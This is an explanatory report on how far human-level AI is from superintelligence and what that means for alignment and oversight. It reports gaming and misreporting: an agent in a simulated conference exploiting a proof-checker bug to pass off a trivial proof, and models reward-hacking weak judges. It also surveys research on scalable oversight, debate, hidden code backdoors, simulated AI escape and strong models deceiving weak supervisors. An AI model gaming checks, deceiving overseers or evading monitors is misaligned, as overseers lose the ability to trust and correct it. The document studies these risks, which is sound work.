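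They also think this goal favors AI with "world models", which predict how a situation will develop, over systems that predict text one piece at a time. But a measure of learning speed does not favor any particular design. ARC Prize found that Astra wrote itself compact rules for how each game worked, and calls these rules symbolic world models. OpenAI has not disclosed Astra's architecture, so this result cannot show which design is best.

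Goldfeder and colleagues reject existing definitions of AGI as infeasible, inconsistent or impossible to assess, but SAI has some of the same problems.

In one respect, SAI is harder to achieve than most versions of AGI, because it has to outperform people at any task they can do, not just match them at most tasks. The No Free Lunch theorems don't rule it out, because it covers only tasks that people can do or that are useful, but most definitions of AGI have similar limits.

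SAI is more consistent, mainly because its name does not include the word "general". But it is unclear whether the system itself or its engineers must do the adapting. Most people would call a single system general if it could learn any human task. If engineers have to build a new specialist system for each task, much of the adaptability belongs to them. Goldfeder and colleagues also criticize Chollet for measuring progress against human intelligence, but SAI still uses humans as a standard because it has to outperform them.

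Learning speed can be measured, but the result depends on the unit. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra used about half as many actions per level as the median person, but people cost far less. ARC Prize paid them about $13 for each game they attempted, so the $18,817 it spent on Astra's 99.9% run would have paid for almost 1,500 human attempts. A simple measure of speed also leaves out prior knowledge and practice, which Chollet's definition takes into account.

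Finally, testers would have to combine learning speeds for different tasks, so they would need to weight the tasks for SAI just as they would for AGI. Suppose one AI learns chemistry in a day and plumbing in a year, while another does the reverse. Which is more adaptable depends on how much each skill matters. Goldfeder and colleagues count only tasks that have "utility", but they acknowledge that they have not defined the term, which could mean economic value, social agreement or something else.

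## How far human level is from superintelligence

The time from AGI to ASI depends on how much AI still has to improve and how fast it is improving when it reaches human level. Genewein and colleagues consider anything from months to decades possible.

### The width of the human range

Yudkowsky has long argued that people exaggerate the differences between human minds. On a scale that also includes mice, chimpanzees and possible machines, the least able person and Einstein would be almost at the same point, because their brains have much the same size and design. An AI might therefore take decades to get from a mouse's level to that of the least able person, and then pass Einstein within a year.

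The blogger Scott Alexander writes in *Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse* that he found this argument very convincing at first. He changed his mind because of data on chess and Go from Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts.

| Task | Time AI took to go from beginner to better than any human |
|---|---|
| Chess | About 49 years |
| English draughts | Over 30 years |
| Go | Over 30 years |
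| StarCraft (a video game) | About 21 years |

The range of human skill in chess is enormous. Elo ratings predict results from the difference between two players' ratings, and a player rated 400 higher should score ten points for every point the opponent scores. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives a rating of about 800 for a beginner and 2,882 for the best human on record. By the Elo formula, the best player should score about 160,000 points for every point the beginner scores.

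Some of the dates are uncertain. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) says only that programs reached beginner level before 1987. Korzekwa (2020) counts StarCraft programs as superhuman from 2018, but AI Impacts elsewhere says programs were at a "high professional level" at the end of the same two decades. According to *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, researchers tested programs on some other tasks only against experts, so nobody knows when those programs surpassed beginners.

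AI has also crossed part of the human range quickly. AI Impacts (2020) reports that AI took three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one at sorting photographs into categories. In 2026, the best published scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games rose within months from under 1% to above OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester.

The game data show that AI can pass through the human range slowly. They are weaker evidence of how wide that range is, because slow progress can make a short distance take a long time. Each figure also covers a single skill, whereas Yudkowsky's argument is about whole minds.

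### Advantages that grow with computing power

A human-level AI would be easier to improve than a person. Genewein and colleagues list several advantages of digital minds that grow with computing power.

Speed is the simplest advantage an AI can have over people. Language models can already take in several books in seconds, and faster chips let an AI think faster or follow more lines of thought at once. It can also have a much larger working memory than any person. Its owners can move it to a better computer, so it does not depend on one body.

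Copying matters even more because, as Gubrud pointed out in 1997, owners do not have to educate each new machine. They can run as many copies as their computers allow, each with everything the original has learned, and stop or restart them as needed.

The copies can also share experience. If a thousand of them spend a day on different jobs, they can exchange full records of what happened. If they are identical, they can also average the changes that learning makes to their internal settings. People have to compress what they know into words, and their students have to learn it again. But a record of what another agent did is not always enough to learn how to act. For example, a record of a driver braking does not show what would have happened if the driver had not braked.

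Biological minds have some advantages too. The kind of computing brains do could in principle use less energy. Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher, argues that people form deep, general concepts partly because they can communicate so little at a time. A machine that can exchange everything may need such concepts less and might never form them.

The digital advantages are all in speed, memory and access to knowledge, and Deutsch accepts that an AI could surpass people in these. Even if he is right that minds cannot differ in any deeper way, the gap between AI and people could become very large.

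### Ten times more computing power a year

Genewein and colleagues estimate how fast "effective" computing power is growing, meaning computing power adjusted for how efficiently AI programs use it. They multiply three annual rates:

- **Hardware:** a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing each year, a trend that has lasted six decades.
- **Investment:** spending on computing hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year for a decade.
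- **Algorithms:** better methods reach the same performance with about a third of the computing each year.

The product, 1.5 × 2.5 × 3, is 11.25, rounded down here to 10. Growing tenfold a year for ten years would multiply effective computing power by 10 billion. There could then be 10 billion copies of each AI running today, which is more than the number of people alive.

Growth in investment is the hardest of the three rates to sustain. If spending grew by a factor of 2.5 each year, an industry that spent $100 billion in one year would spend nearly $1 quadrillion ten years later, several times the annual output of the world economy. Genewein and colleagues therefore also consider a case without investment growth. Improvements in hardware and algorithms alone would divide the cost of a fixed amount of AI work by about 4.5 each year, which they round down to four. At the rounded rate, work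 that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 after six years, $15,000 after eight, and just under $1,000 after ten.

The rate for hardware is the most certain. Estimates for algorithms range from three to six times a year, and using six would double the total to 22.5.

Hardware improved about 1.5 times a year, or roughly 400 million-fold over the 49 years that chess programs took to cross the human range. If effective computing power grows tenfold a year, the same increase would take under nine years, and the 21 years for StarCraft would shrink to less than four. These estimates are rough, and the actual times should be somewhat longer because game programs also gained from better algorithms and bigger machines.

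The biggest uncertainty is how much the extra computing power will improve ability. If each step forward in ability requires ten times as much computing power, tenfold annual growth produces one step a year. If ability rises in proportion to computing power, it also grows tenfold a year. Genewein and colleagues think either is possible, or anything in between.

### Four routes beyond human level

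Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to ASI, and expect developers to follow several at once.

Developers scale up AI by adding chips, electricity, data and money, which gives them larger models that can spend longer on each problem. But the supply of good text may run out this decade, and moving data between thousands of chips can take up a growing share of computing time.

AI can produce some of the missing data itself. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess by playing against itself. It searched ahead from each position and learned from the moves it found, so its next search started from better guesses. Developers can do something similar with language models by using a lot of computing power to generate answers and training the next model on the best ones. This works well when a program can check the answers, as in chess or formal mathematics. Training repeatedly on unchecked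 output can make a model worse.

More computing power helps some designs more than others. A chess engine that is bad at choosing which moves to ignore would gain little from a faster computer.

**New methods.** On this route, research produces AI that can do things its predecessors could not, such as continuing to learn after its release. Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that the current method of training a large model and then freezing it is not enough even for AGI. They expect some of the missing abilities to come from gradual additions. Completely new designs are almost impossible to forecast.

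One possible obstacle is the "abstraction barrier". Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of Genewein et al., hypothesizes that models trained on human writing inherit human concepts and may be unable to form their own. Genewein and colleagues think it very unlikely that a modern model could work out general relativity if it were trained on just as much text, but with only the science known before Newton.

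That is plausible, but no single person in 1650 could have done so either. It took generations of people who could make observations and build instruments. The example therefore shows that new concepts need time and contact with the world, which AI might also have. Recent AI proofs do not settle the question, because a proof can be new even if it uses only concepts mathematicians already had.

One route to superintelligence is to organize many AGIs into a group that could do what none of its members can, as a research institute can solve problems that no single scientist could. An AGI running a company could in effect talk to every employee, so it would need fewer layers of management.

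The main doubt is whether copies of one model would work well as a team. Human groups benefit from dividing up the work and from members who think differently, but copies may all make the same mistake. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study by Paglieri and colleagues in which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly difficult conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly. Other agents protested, tried to alert the organizers and finally staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating.

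In recursive improvement, AI does research that produces better AI, which then does better research. This research can improve the designs of AI systems, the data they learn from, or the way groups of them divide up work. Weak versions already exist, since AI helps to write research code and design chips.

The process needs reliable feedback, because developers who cannot tell whether a new version is better may select one that has merely learned to exploit a flaw in the test. Comparing versions becomes harder above human level, where there are no human answers to check against. Genewein and colleagues consider this "evaluation problem" one of the most plausible practical barriers.

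### Whether progress can keep accelerating

Suppose that AI's ability doubles in 12 months and that each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The doublings take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and so on, and however many there are, their total never exceeds 24 months. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth, and it is the strict meaning of a technological "singularity". If each doubling instead takes twice as long as the one before, the first four take 15 years.

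The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that the case for an intelligence explosion relies on implausible assumptions about growth. Genewein and colleagues agree that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption, since growth in natural systems usually levels off long before it becomes infinite. They do not know when growth in AI research would level off.

Progress may slow because discoveries get harder as a field matures. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that maintaining the historical rate of improvement in computer chips took about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues reply that artificial researchers are much easier to add than human ones. If the number a company could run for the same cost grew tenfold a year, it would be 18 times as large after about 15 months.

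This reply covers only the thinking part of research. Suppose a project needs ten weeks of thinking and five weeks of experiments. If AI makes the thinking ten times faster, the project takes six weeks instead of 15. Even infinitely fast thinking could not get it below five. Better researchers might also reduce the time spent on experiments by choosing more informative ones or replacing some with simulations. AI might therefore speed up progress more in software than in chip-making and medicine, which depend more on physical processes.

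Governments or companies could also slow AI down deliberately, perhaps after a serious accident. Competition between countries would make this difficult.

### Evidence from inside Anthropic

The best evidence about recursive improvement so far comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. It spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, using internal performance data and interviews with about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

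The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis, and it drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders also cannot check the main reasons for it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

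A doubling of overall progress would imply a much larger effect on researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why in three steps:

1. Progress comes from both computing power and better software. If the two contribute equally and only software speeds up, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
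2. Better software needs both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where these matter equally, the speed of software progress is proportional to the square root of the speed of the researchers' work. Researchers would then have to work four to nine times as fast.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after some months the figure needs to be higher, perhaps around ten.

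In informal polls, Anthropic staff said that AI made them 12 times as fast. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, finds such numbers implausible. By his calculation, even a sevenfold speedup would mean that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI. When OpenAI surveyed its own researchers, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the latest AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speedup of only 1.3 times.

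The survey probably understates the total effect, since GPT-5.2 was already useful. But Tadepalli also offers a good alternative explanation for part of Anthropic's acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not in that used for experiments, and a company whose researchers became more productive would have good reason to give them more computing power for experiments.

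### Forecasts in November 2026

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its predictions sharply after METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. At that point, an AI company would rather have its research done by AI alone than by a team of the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

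The group used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher will arrive. Extrapolating the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", or judgement about what to try, gives July or September 2027. Extrapolating the speedups that researchers report gives mid-2028. The group's main model, restricted to scenarios that fit its reading of METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027. The methods agree fairly well, but most of them depend on data from Anthropic, so an error in that data could affect several of the estimates.

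The group's forecasts have also moved a lot. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shifted one member's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change. Even the most aggressive version of their August model gave less than a 4% chance of the acceleration they now think had happened by November.

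Others expect somewhat slower progress. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little below 50%. He also reports that Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

Tadepalli's strongest objection is to the step from AI that is superhuman at AI research to AI that is superhuman at nearly everything, which the forecasters treat as one more research milestone. An AI that designs excellent learning programs may still need data from hospitals, courts or factories before it can surpass the people who work there. METR studied only AI research, so its findings do not show how long that would take.

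"Better than top experts at virtually all tasks" is also a lower standard than the one Genewein and colleagues set for ASI, although running many copies of an AI that meets the lower standard might close much of the gap.

### Superhuman before it is human-level

Even a complete record of AI's progress would not give one interval between AGI and ASI, because its abilities are so uneven. Take an imaginary AI with only three abilities:

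| Ability | Passes the median adult | Passes the best experts |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Year 1 | Year 3 |
| Programming | Year 2 | Year 4 |
| Long-term memory | Year 6 | Year 7 |

If both AGI and ASI require all three abilities, AGI arrives in year 6 and ASI in year 7. If both require only two of the three, AGI arrives in year 2 and ASI in year 4. If AGI requires all three but ASI only two, ASI arrives in year 4, two years before AGI.

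If a definition of AGI requires every human ability, AGI arrives only when the AI's weakest ability reaches human level. In this example, the AI has by then been better than the best mathematicians for three years. Genewein and colleagues also expect the first real AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start, because AI is already superhuman in many respects.

The time left to reach ASI then depends mostly on how long the weakest abilities take to go from the level of an ordinary adult to beyond the best experts. In chess, that kind of progress took decades. It could be much faster where the gap comes from a design flaw that AI researchers can fix, as may be true of long-term memory, and slow for abilities that depend on experience of the physical world, such as repairing old buildings.

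AI may become superhuman at AI research early. An AI could replace the best AI researchers and still fail a test of AGI because it forgot what its users had told it the day before. Recursive improvement would then begin before AGI, and the research that brought the AI's memory up to human level might also raise it well above that level.

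## What the distinction changes in alignment and testing

Alignment is the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend, and much of it depends on people judging what an AI produces. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like those rated highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones, which they usually can with a human-level AI but may not be able to with a superintelligent one.

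Suppose an AI proposes treating a bowel disease with a modified gut bacterium, and a hospital asks a microbiologist, a statistician and a doctor to review it. If the AI works at the level of a good human researcher, the proposal is perhaps ten pages long and uses methods the reviewers know. They can redo the statistics, look up the references and ask for a small trial first. They will miss some errors, as reviewers of human proposals do, but they know what kinds to look for.

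A superintelligent AI might support the same proposal with thousands of pages of analysis and a new theory of the immune system. The reviewers could still check individual calculations and ask for a trial, but they might not notice that the theory leaves something out, or that the bacterium would spread to people who never took it. If they approve whatever looks convincing, training will reward the AI for being convincing. An AI could learn to exploit this without planning to deceive anyone.

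Some work is easy to check however clever its author is. A computer can verify every step of a formal proof. But somebody still has to confirm that the theorem matches the question they wanted answered, and nobody can yet state "this bacterium is safe" as a theorem.

Human-level AI also creates a problem of quantity, because its copies could write thousands of proposals a day. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no research on extending human oversight to that much AI output.

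### AGI as a stage towards ASI

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work out, within four years, how to align superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment, led it. OpenAI admitted in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that it had no way to control a superintelligent AI and that its existing techniques would not be enough.

The team planned to align superintelligence indirectly, by first building a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" whose work people could still check. It would then run this system on a vast amount of computing power to work out how to align more capable ones. The team chose superintelligence rather than AGI as its final target because it did not know how fast AI would develop and preferred to prepare for the harder case.

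To align the first automated researcher, the team would use AI to help people evaluate AI, search automatically for bad behavior and for suspicious patterns inside the model, and deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its tests caught them.

The plan needs a period in which AI is good enough to do useful alignment research but not so good that people can no longer check its work. Uneven abilities could make this period short or hard to recognize. A method for aligning the next model is also a research proposal, so its reviewers face the same difficulty as the hospital's reviewers. Leike answered that each generation of AI only has to help align the next one, which is much easier than aligning a superintelligence in one step. Each step is easier, but a mistake that nobody notices in one generation could carry over to all the later ones.

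### Weak teachers and strong students

The team's best-known experiment used two AI models to imitate people supervising a superintelligence. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, let a small model play the part of the people and a large one the part of the superintelligence. They proceeded in three steps:

1. They trained the weak model on correct answers to a task, then had it label new examples, including some it got wrong.
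2. They trained the strong model on those flawed labels.
3. They trained another copy of the strong model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision.

They then calculated how much of the gap between the weak model and the perfectly supervised one the student had closed:

share recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the perfectly supervised model 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap. A student that copied all of its teacher's mistakes would recover none of it.

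On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its teacher was a model at the level of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Adding a training term that encouraged GPT-4 to be confident in its own answers raised this to nearly 80%. Burns and colleagues think this is possible because the strong model already has the abilities the task requires, so the teacher's labels only have to indicate which ones to use.

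The results were much worse for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. Of the tasks tested, this one is the closest to real alignment work, because developers use such predictions to train their models.

Burns and colleagues also give two reasons the real problem may be harder. A superintelligent student would probably be good at predicting human errors, so it might learn to reproduce them. And GPT-4's training text included a great deal of human-level work, whereas a superintelligent student would have no text showing superhuman work to learn from.

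The teacher's mistakes in this experiment were unintentional, and the student had no incentive to mislead it. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) raised the possibility that strong models might deceive weak supervisors, for example by behaving well only where the supervisor can recognize bad behavior. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) got better results by ignoring the teacher's labels when they were likely to harm the student's performance, but described existing methods as far from recovering what strong models can do.

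### What followed the superalignment team

OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received that share. OpenAI closed the team in May 2024, the same month both of its leaders left.

Several groups have since taken over parts of its work. OpenAI's job advertisement *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* describes one team that studies how to supervise increasingly intelligent systems and builds tools the company already uses, such as automated code review and monitoring of its coding agent. A separate "mission alignment" team promoted OpenAI's aim of making AGI benefit everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company later moved the team's seven members elsewhere. In 2026, OpenAI also dissolved its Preparedness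 team and spread the work across other departments, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Fame Systems' *IT Trends & Tips for Users*.

The idea behind the 2023 plan has outlasted the team. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote about keeping increasingly capable AI aligned. Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes his position in a post with the same title. Pachocki expects recursive improvement within a few years and says that developers have been steering AI towards it and towards automated alignment researchers. He also says OpenAI will hold back from scaling up its models when necessary.

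In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The 2023 plan had treated superintelligence as something to align, however capable it was. A limit relative to people would require someone to decide which people to compare superintelligence with and to measure the gap.

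### Google DeepMind's plan stops at the best experts

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), covers AI that matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, a level Morris and colleagues call "Exceptional AGI". The plan leaves new risks from superintelligence to future work.

The plan focuses on two dangers. In *misuse*, a person tells the AI to do harm. In *misalignment*, the AI knowingly does something harmful that its developers did not intend, such as giving a wrong answer that it knows will satisfy the people checking it. The plan has two defenses against misalignment. Developers first try to train a model that has good aims. In case that fails, they also monitor the model and limit what it can access, as they would with an employee they did not trust.

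Shah and colleagues see nothing that would stop AI from surpassing human level, and they accept that AI gets harder to supervise as its abilities further exceed those of its overseers. They therefore want AI to help supervise AI, as OpenAI did. Unlike OpenAI's superalignment team, they do not mainly aim to build an automated safety researcher, though they say developers could adapt their approach for that purpose.

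The limit at the 99th percentile makes sense only if developers will have time to prepare for the next level. Shah and colleagues assume "approximate continuity", that gradual increases in computing power and research effort will not produce large sudden jumps in general ability. If that holds, developers can test their methods on each new model and correct them before the next one.

This assumption is about how large each step is, not how long it takes. If every doubling of computing power brings a modest improvement, progress is continuous whether a doubling takes a year or a week. But a safety team that needs two months to test each model could keep up only if a doubling takes a year. Shah and colleagues recognize the problem and suggest handing more of the safety work to AI if progress accelerates. That again requires people to trust work they have little time to check.

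### Oversight as the gap widens

Scalable oversight means methods that help weaker overseers judge the work of more capable AI. One of the more studied methods is *debate*, in which two AIs argue for different answers, or one criticizes the other's answer, and a weaker judge decides who is right. In the hospital example, a second AI might point out that page 2,317 assumes the bacterium cannot survive outside the body. The reviewers would then have to check only that assumption, which they could do in a laboratory.

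In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how well such methods work when the overseer is much weaker than the AI it oversees. They had language models of different strengths play four games in which one side tries to get past the other's oversight. They rated each model's general ability with Elo scores based on how often users preferred its answers. They then used the results to estimate the overseer's chance of success against an AI rated 400 points higher.

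| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which AI is defending the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a flaw hidden in a computer program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest of the four success rates, but a judge guessing at random would be right 50% of the time. In the other games, an overseer playing at random would almost never win, so even a 10% success rate reflects some skill. All four rates fall further as the gap grows.

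These estimates already allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks an even stronger one. Every link has to hold, so three links with a 90% chance each give the whole chain a 73% chance.

The games also differ in who gains more from extra intelligence. In most of the debate tests, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at winning. In Backdoor Code, the attackers gained more than the overseers, mainly by producing working flaws more often rather than by hiding them better. The models were playing assigned roles, so the results may not apply to an AI that is actually trying to escape.

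Later experiments have made debate look more useful under certain conditions. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems using only the verdicts of a weaker AI judge. Without a critic, the model soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes (reward hacking), so its ratings rose while its answers got worse. With a critic, its accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and then held up through much more training. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between 72.6% and 77.3%.

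At first, though, the critic learned to win nearly every time by writing at length, which swayed the judge. Kenton and colleagues had to limit it to 150 words. They acknowledge that a short limit may keep a critic from explaining a complicated flaw, and the flaws in a superintelligent AI's work could be very complicated. When they used an even weaker judge, the model learned to exploit it faster, although an extra round of debate offset this.

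In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairings of strong debaters with weaker judges and found that debate helped in three. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. If the pattern holds, a wider gap in ability would give the critic a greater advantage in recognizing wrong answers but make its claims harder for the judge to check.

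*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence about human judges. Its five experiments tested 507 people on little-known scientific topics, and about half began with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised the share of correct judgments from 41.3% to 57.6%, a large improvement but still only about eight points above chance. Hearing from a single AI adviser that might be arguing for the wrong answer did not help. Combining several people's votes, with more weight given to confident ones, raised accuracy to 65.3%.

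AI judges in the same study started out much more accurate, but debate helped them less reliably. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% with debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. This is a problem for plans that rely on AI for most oversight.

The weakest judges may do better when AIs cooperate than when they debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AIs worked through their disagreement together instead of each trying to win. Compared with debate, this helped the weakest judge by 6.3% but made stronger judges slightly worse. Agreement between two AIs is reassuring only if they don't share a blind spot or a reason to mislead the judge.

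The researchers knew the right answers in all of these experiments, but nobody would know them in the case that matters most. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports that, as of October 2026, there was no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in producing its models.

### Whether alignment has to work the first time

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that no amount of testing on weaker systems is enough. Developers can learn from their mistakes only while AI is too weak to defeat humanity. Their methods then have to work on the first AI that is strong enough to do so, because if they fail, nobody will be left to try again. Engineers have the same difficulty with space probes, which they can test on the ground but cannot repair after launch.

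The argument does not depend on a sudden jump in ability. An AI that would lose a conflict with people has a reason to cooperate whatever its aims are, so its good behavior is weak evidence of what it would do if it could win. Even if its abilities grew slowly, it would at some point become able to win, and it would then no longer have that reason to cooperate.

People who expect gradual change reply that developers can still learn a lot from earlier systems. In 2022, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the first critical attempt has to succeed but argued that earlier experiments and failures are still informative. If models tend to cheat, some should cheat clumsily before any can do it well. Testers can also create fake opportunities to escape and see which models take them. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, its predecessors can help guard it.

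These replies are convincing as long as the steps are small and the tests look real. But a capable model might recognize a false opportunity, and its predecessors can guard it well only if developers aligned them properly. Gradual progress also involves more than one dangerous step. Engels and colleagues point out that if every failure is permanent, the chance of keeping control shrinks with each new system. With a 10% risk per generation, the chance of getting through ten generations is about 35%.

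Rapid progress could also weaken the case for gradualism without proving it wrong. *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) says that within six months of fully automating AI research, developers could see more progress in algorithms than in the nearly ten years before. Christiano thinks this would produce superintelligence and make alignment harder just as failure became more dangerous. He puts the overall risk of a catastrophic loss of control at about 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but stresses that the estimates are only his own judgment.

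The disagreement is therefore mostly about how well a test on one system predicts the behavior of the next. The first critical attempt resembles many attempts that developers have already made if the two systems are close in ability and situation, but not if an AI can go from needing people's cooperation to not needing it between one test and the next.

### How close one skill is to another

Both the breadth and the level of an AI's abilities matter for safety. A superhuman Go program can only place stones on a board. A general AI trying to win at Go might work out that people play badly when tired, and that a phone call in the middle of the night would keep its opponent awake. Its developers cannot prevent such tactics by listing forbidden Go moves.

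The distinction suggests building AI that lacks dangerous skills. Yudkowsky illustrates why this is difficult with the example of an AI that can drive blue cars but not red ones. Driving a red car takes the same skills, so developers would have to add a safeguard to stop the AI from doing it. If the safeguard failed, the AI could drive red cars.

Some skills are separate, as programs showed by mastering chess and Go without general intelligence. But the method used for Go was more general than the program it produced. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* points out that a version of the method behind AlphaGo, the first program to beat the top human Go players, later broke records in chess and did well at Atari video games.

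A superhuman engineer that knows little about people lies between these extremes. It could probably design a stronger alloy or a more efficient turbine without knowing any psychology. It would be worse at designing a cockpit, because that requires knowing how frightened pilots misread instruments. An AI trained only on physical measurements might have this mix of abilities, while one trained on ordinary human writing would learn a lot of psychology whether or not its developers wanted it to.

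An engineering AI that starts out knowing no psychology might still learn it quickly. Developers could test this by giving a copy of the AI some books and conversations and measuring how long it takes to become persuasive. If it took only an afternoon, its initial ignorance would not be much of a safeguard.

A specialist could also be more dangerous than a generalist. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a forum post, imagines that an AI has scores for social, spatial and scientific ability and that its power is their product. Suppose that these three AIs are equally hard to build:

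| Social | Spatial | Scientific | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 20 | 5 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 5 | 5 | 2,500 |

The most powerful AI in the example is a master manipulator that is weak at everything else. The numbers are invented, and different ones would change the result, but the example shows that an AI could be dangerous long before it met any definition of AGI. In the comments, one reader objects that a narrow AI has only one way to succeed, whereas a general AI can look for the easiest way.

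### Specialized services and AI without goals

Two proposals describe how to get the benefits of superintelligence without building a general agent, a system that pursues its own goals across many fields. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler described "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems, each doing a limited job. One might translate, another might design circuits, and others would develop new services as needed. Together they could do everything an AGI could, but no single system would have a reason or the means to take control.

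The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" in 2025. One part would develop theories to explain its observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions and estimate how uncertain each answer is. The system could understand the world very broadly, but its designers would train it to explain and predict, not to pursue goals. Bengio and colleagues also want to use it as a guard that estimates the probability of harm before another AI acts and blocks the action if that probability is too high.

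Drexler proposes to limit each system's range of skills, while Bengio proposes to limit its aims. Drexler's proposal works only if skills are as separate as Go and psychology, not as close as driving a blue car and driving a red one. Bengio's works only if an AI can become very good at predicting the world without learning to pursue goals in it.

The weakness of both is that people can build agents from them. A company could connect a planning service to a purchasing service and a messaging service, and let them run without supervision. Someone could ask a Scientist AI which action is most likely to make them rich, have a simple program carry out the answer, and repeat. A commenter on *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* makes a similar point about narrow tools, which give overwhelming ability in one field to a person who supplies the general intelligence. Demand for agents is also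 strong, because most customers would rather have the work done than get advice about it.

Neither proposal makes superhuman work easy to check. The hospital's reviewers would still struggle with thousands of pages about a bacterium, but they would have less reason to suspect that the author had hidden something from them.

### Thresholds for particular dangers

Company safety frameworks mostly avoid the question of whether a model is an AGI and ask whether it can do certain dangerous things. Shah and colleagues describe how this works for misuse:

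1. The company works out how somebody could use AI to cause severe harm, for example by attacking power stations.
2. It chooses the level of ability at which this would become possible.
3. It gives the model tasks that require that ability.
4. If the model fails, the company can argue that it is safe because it is incapable. If it succeeds, the company adds protections, such as stronger security, monitoring or limits on who may use the model.

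The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had thresholds for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reached the "High" level in biology if it could meaningfully help someone with basic training create a known biological threat. The top level for self-improvement was full automation of AI research.

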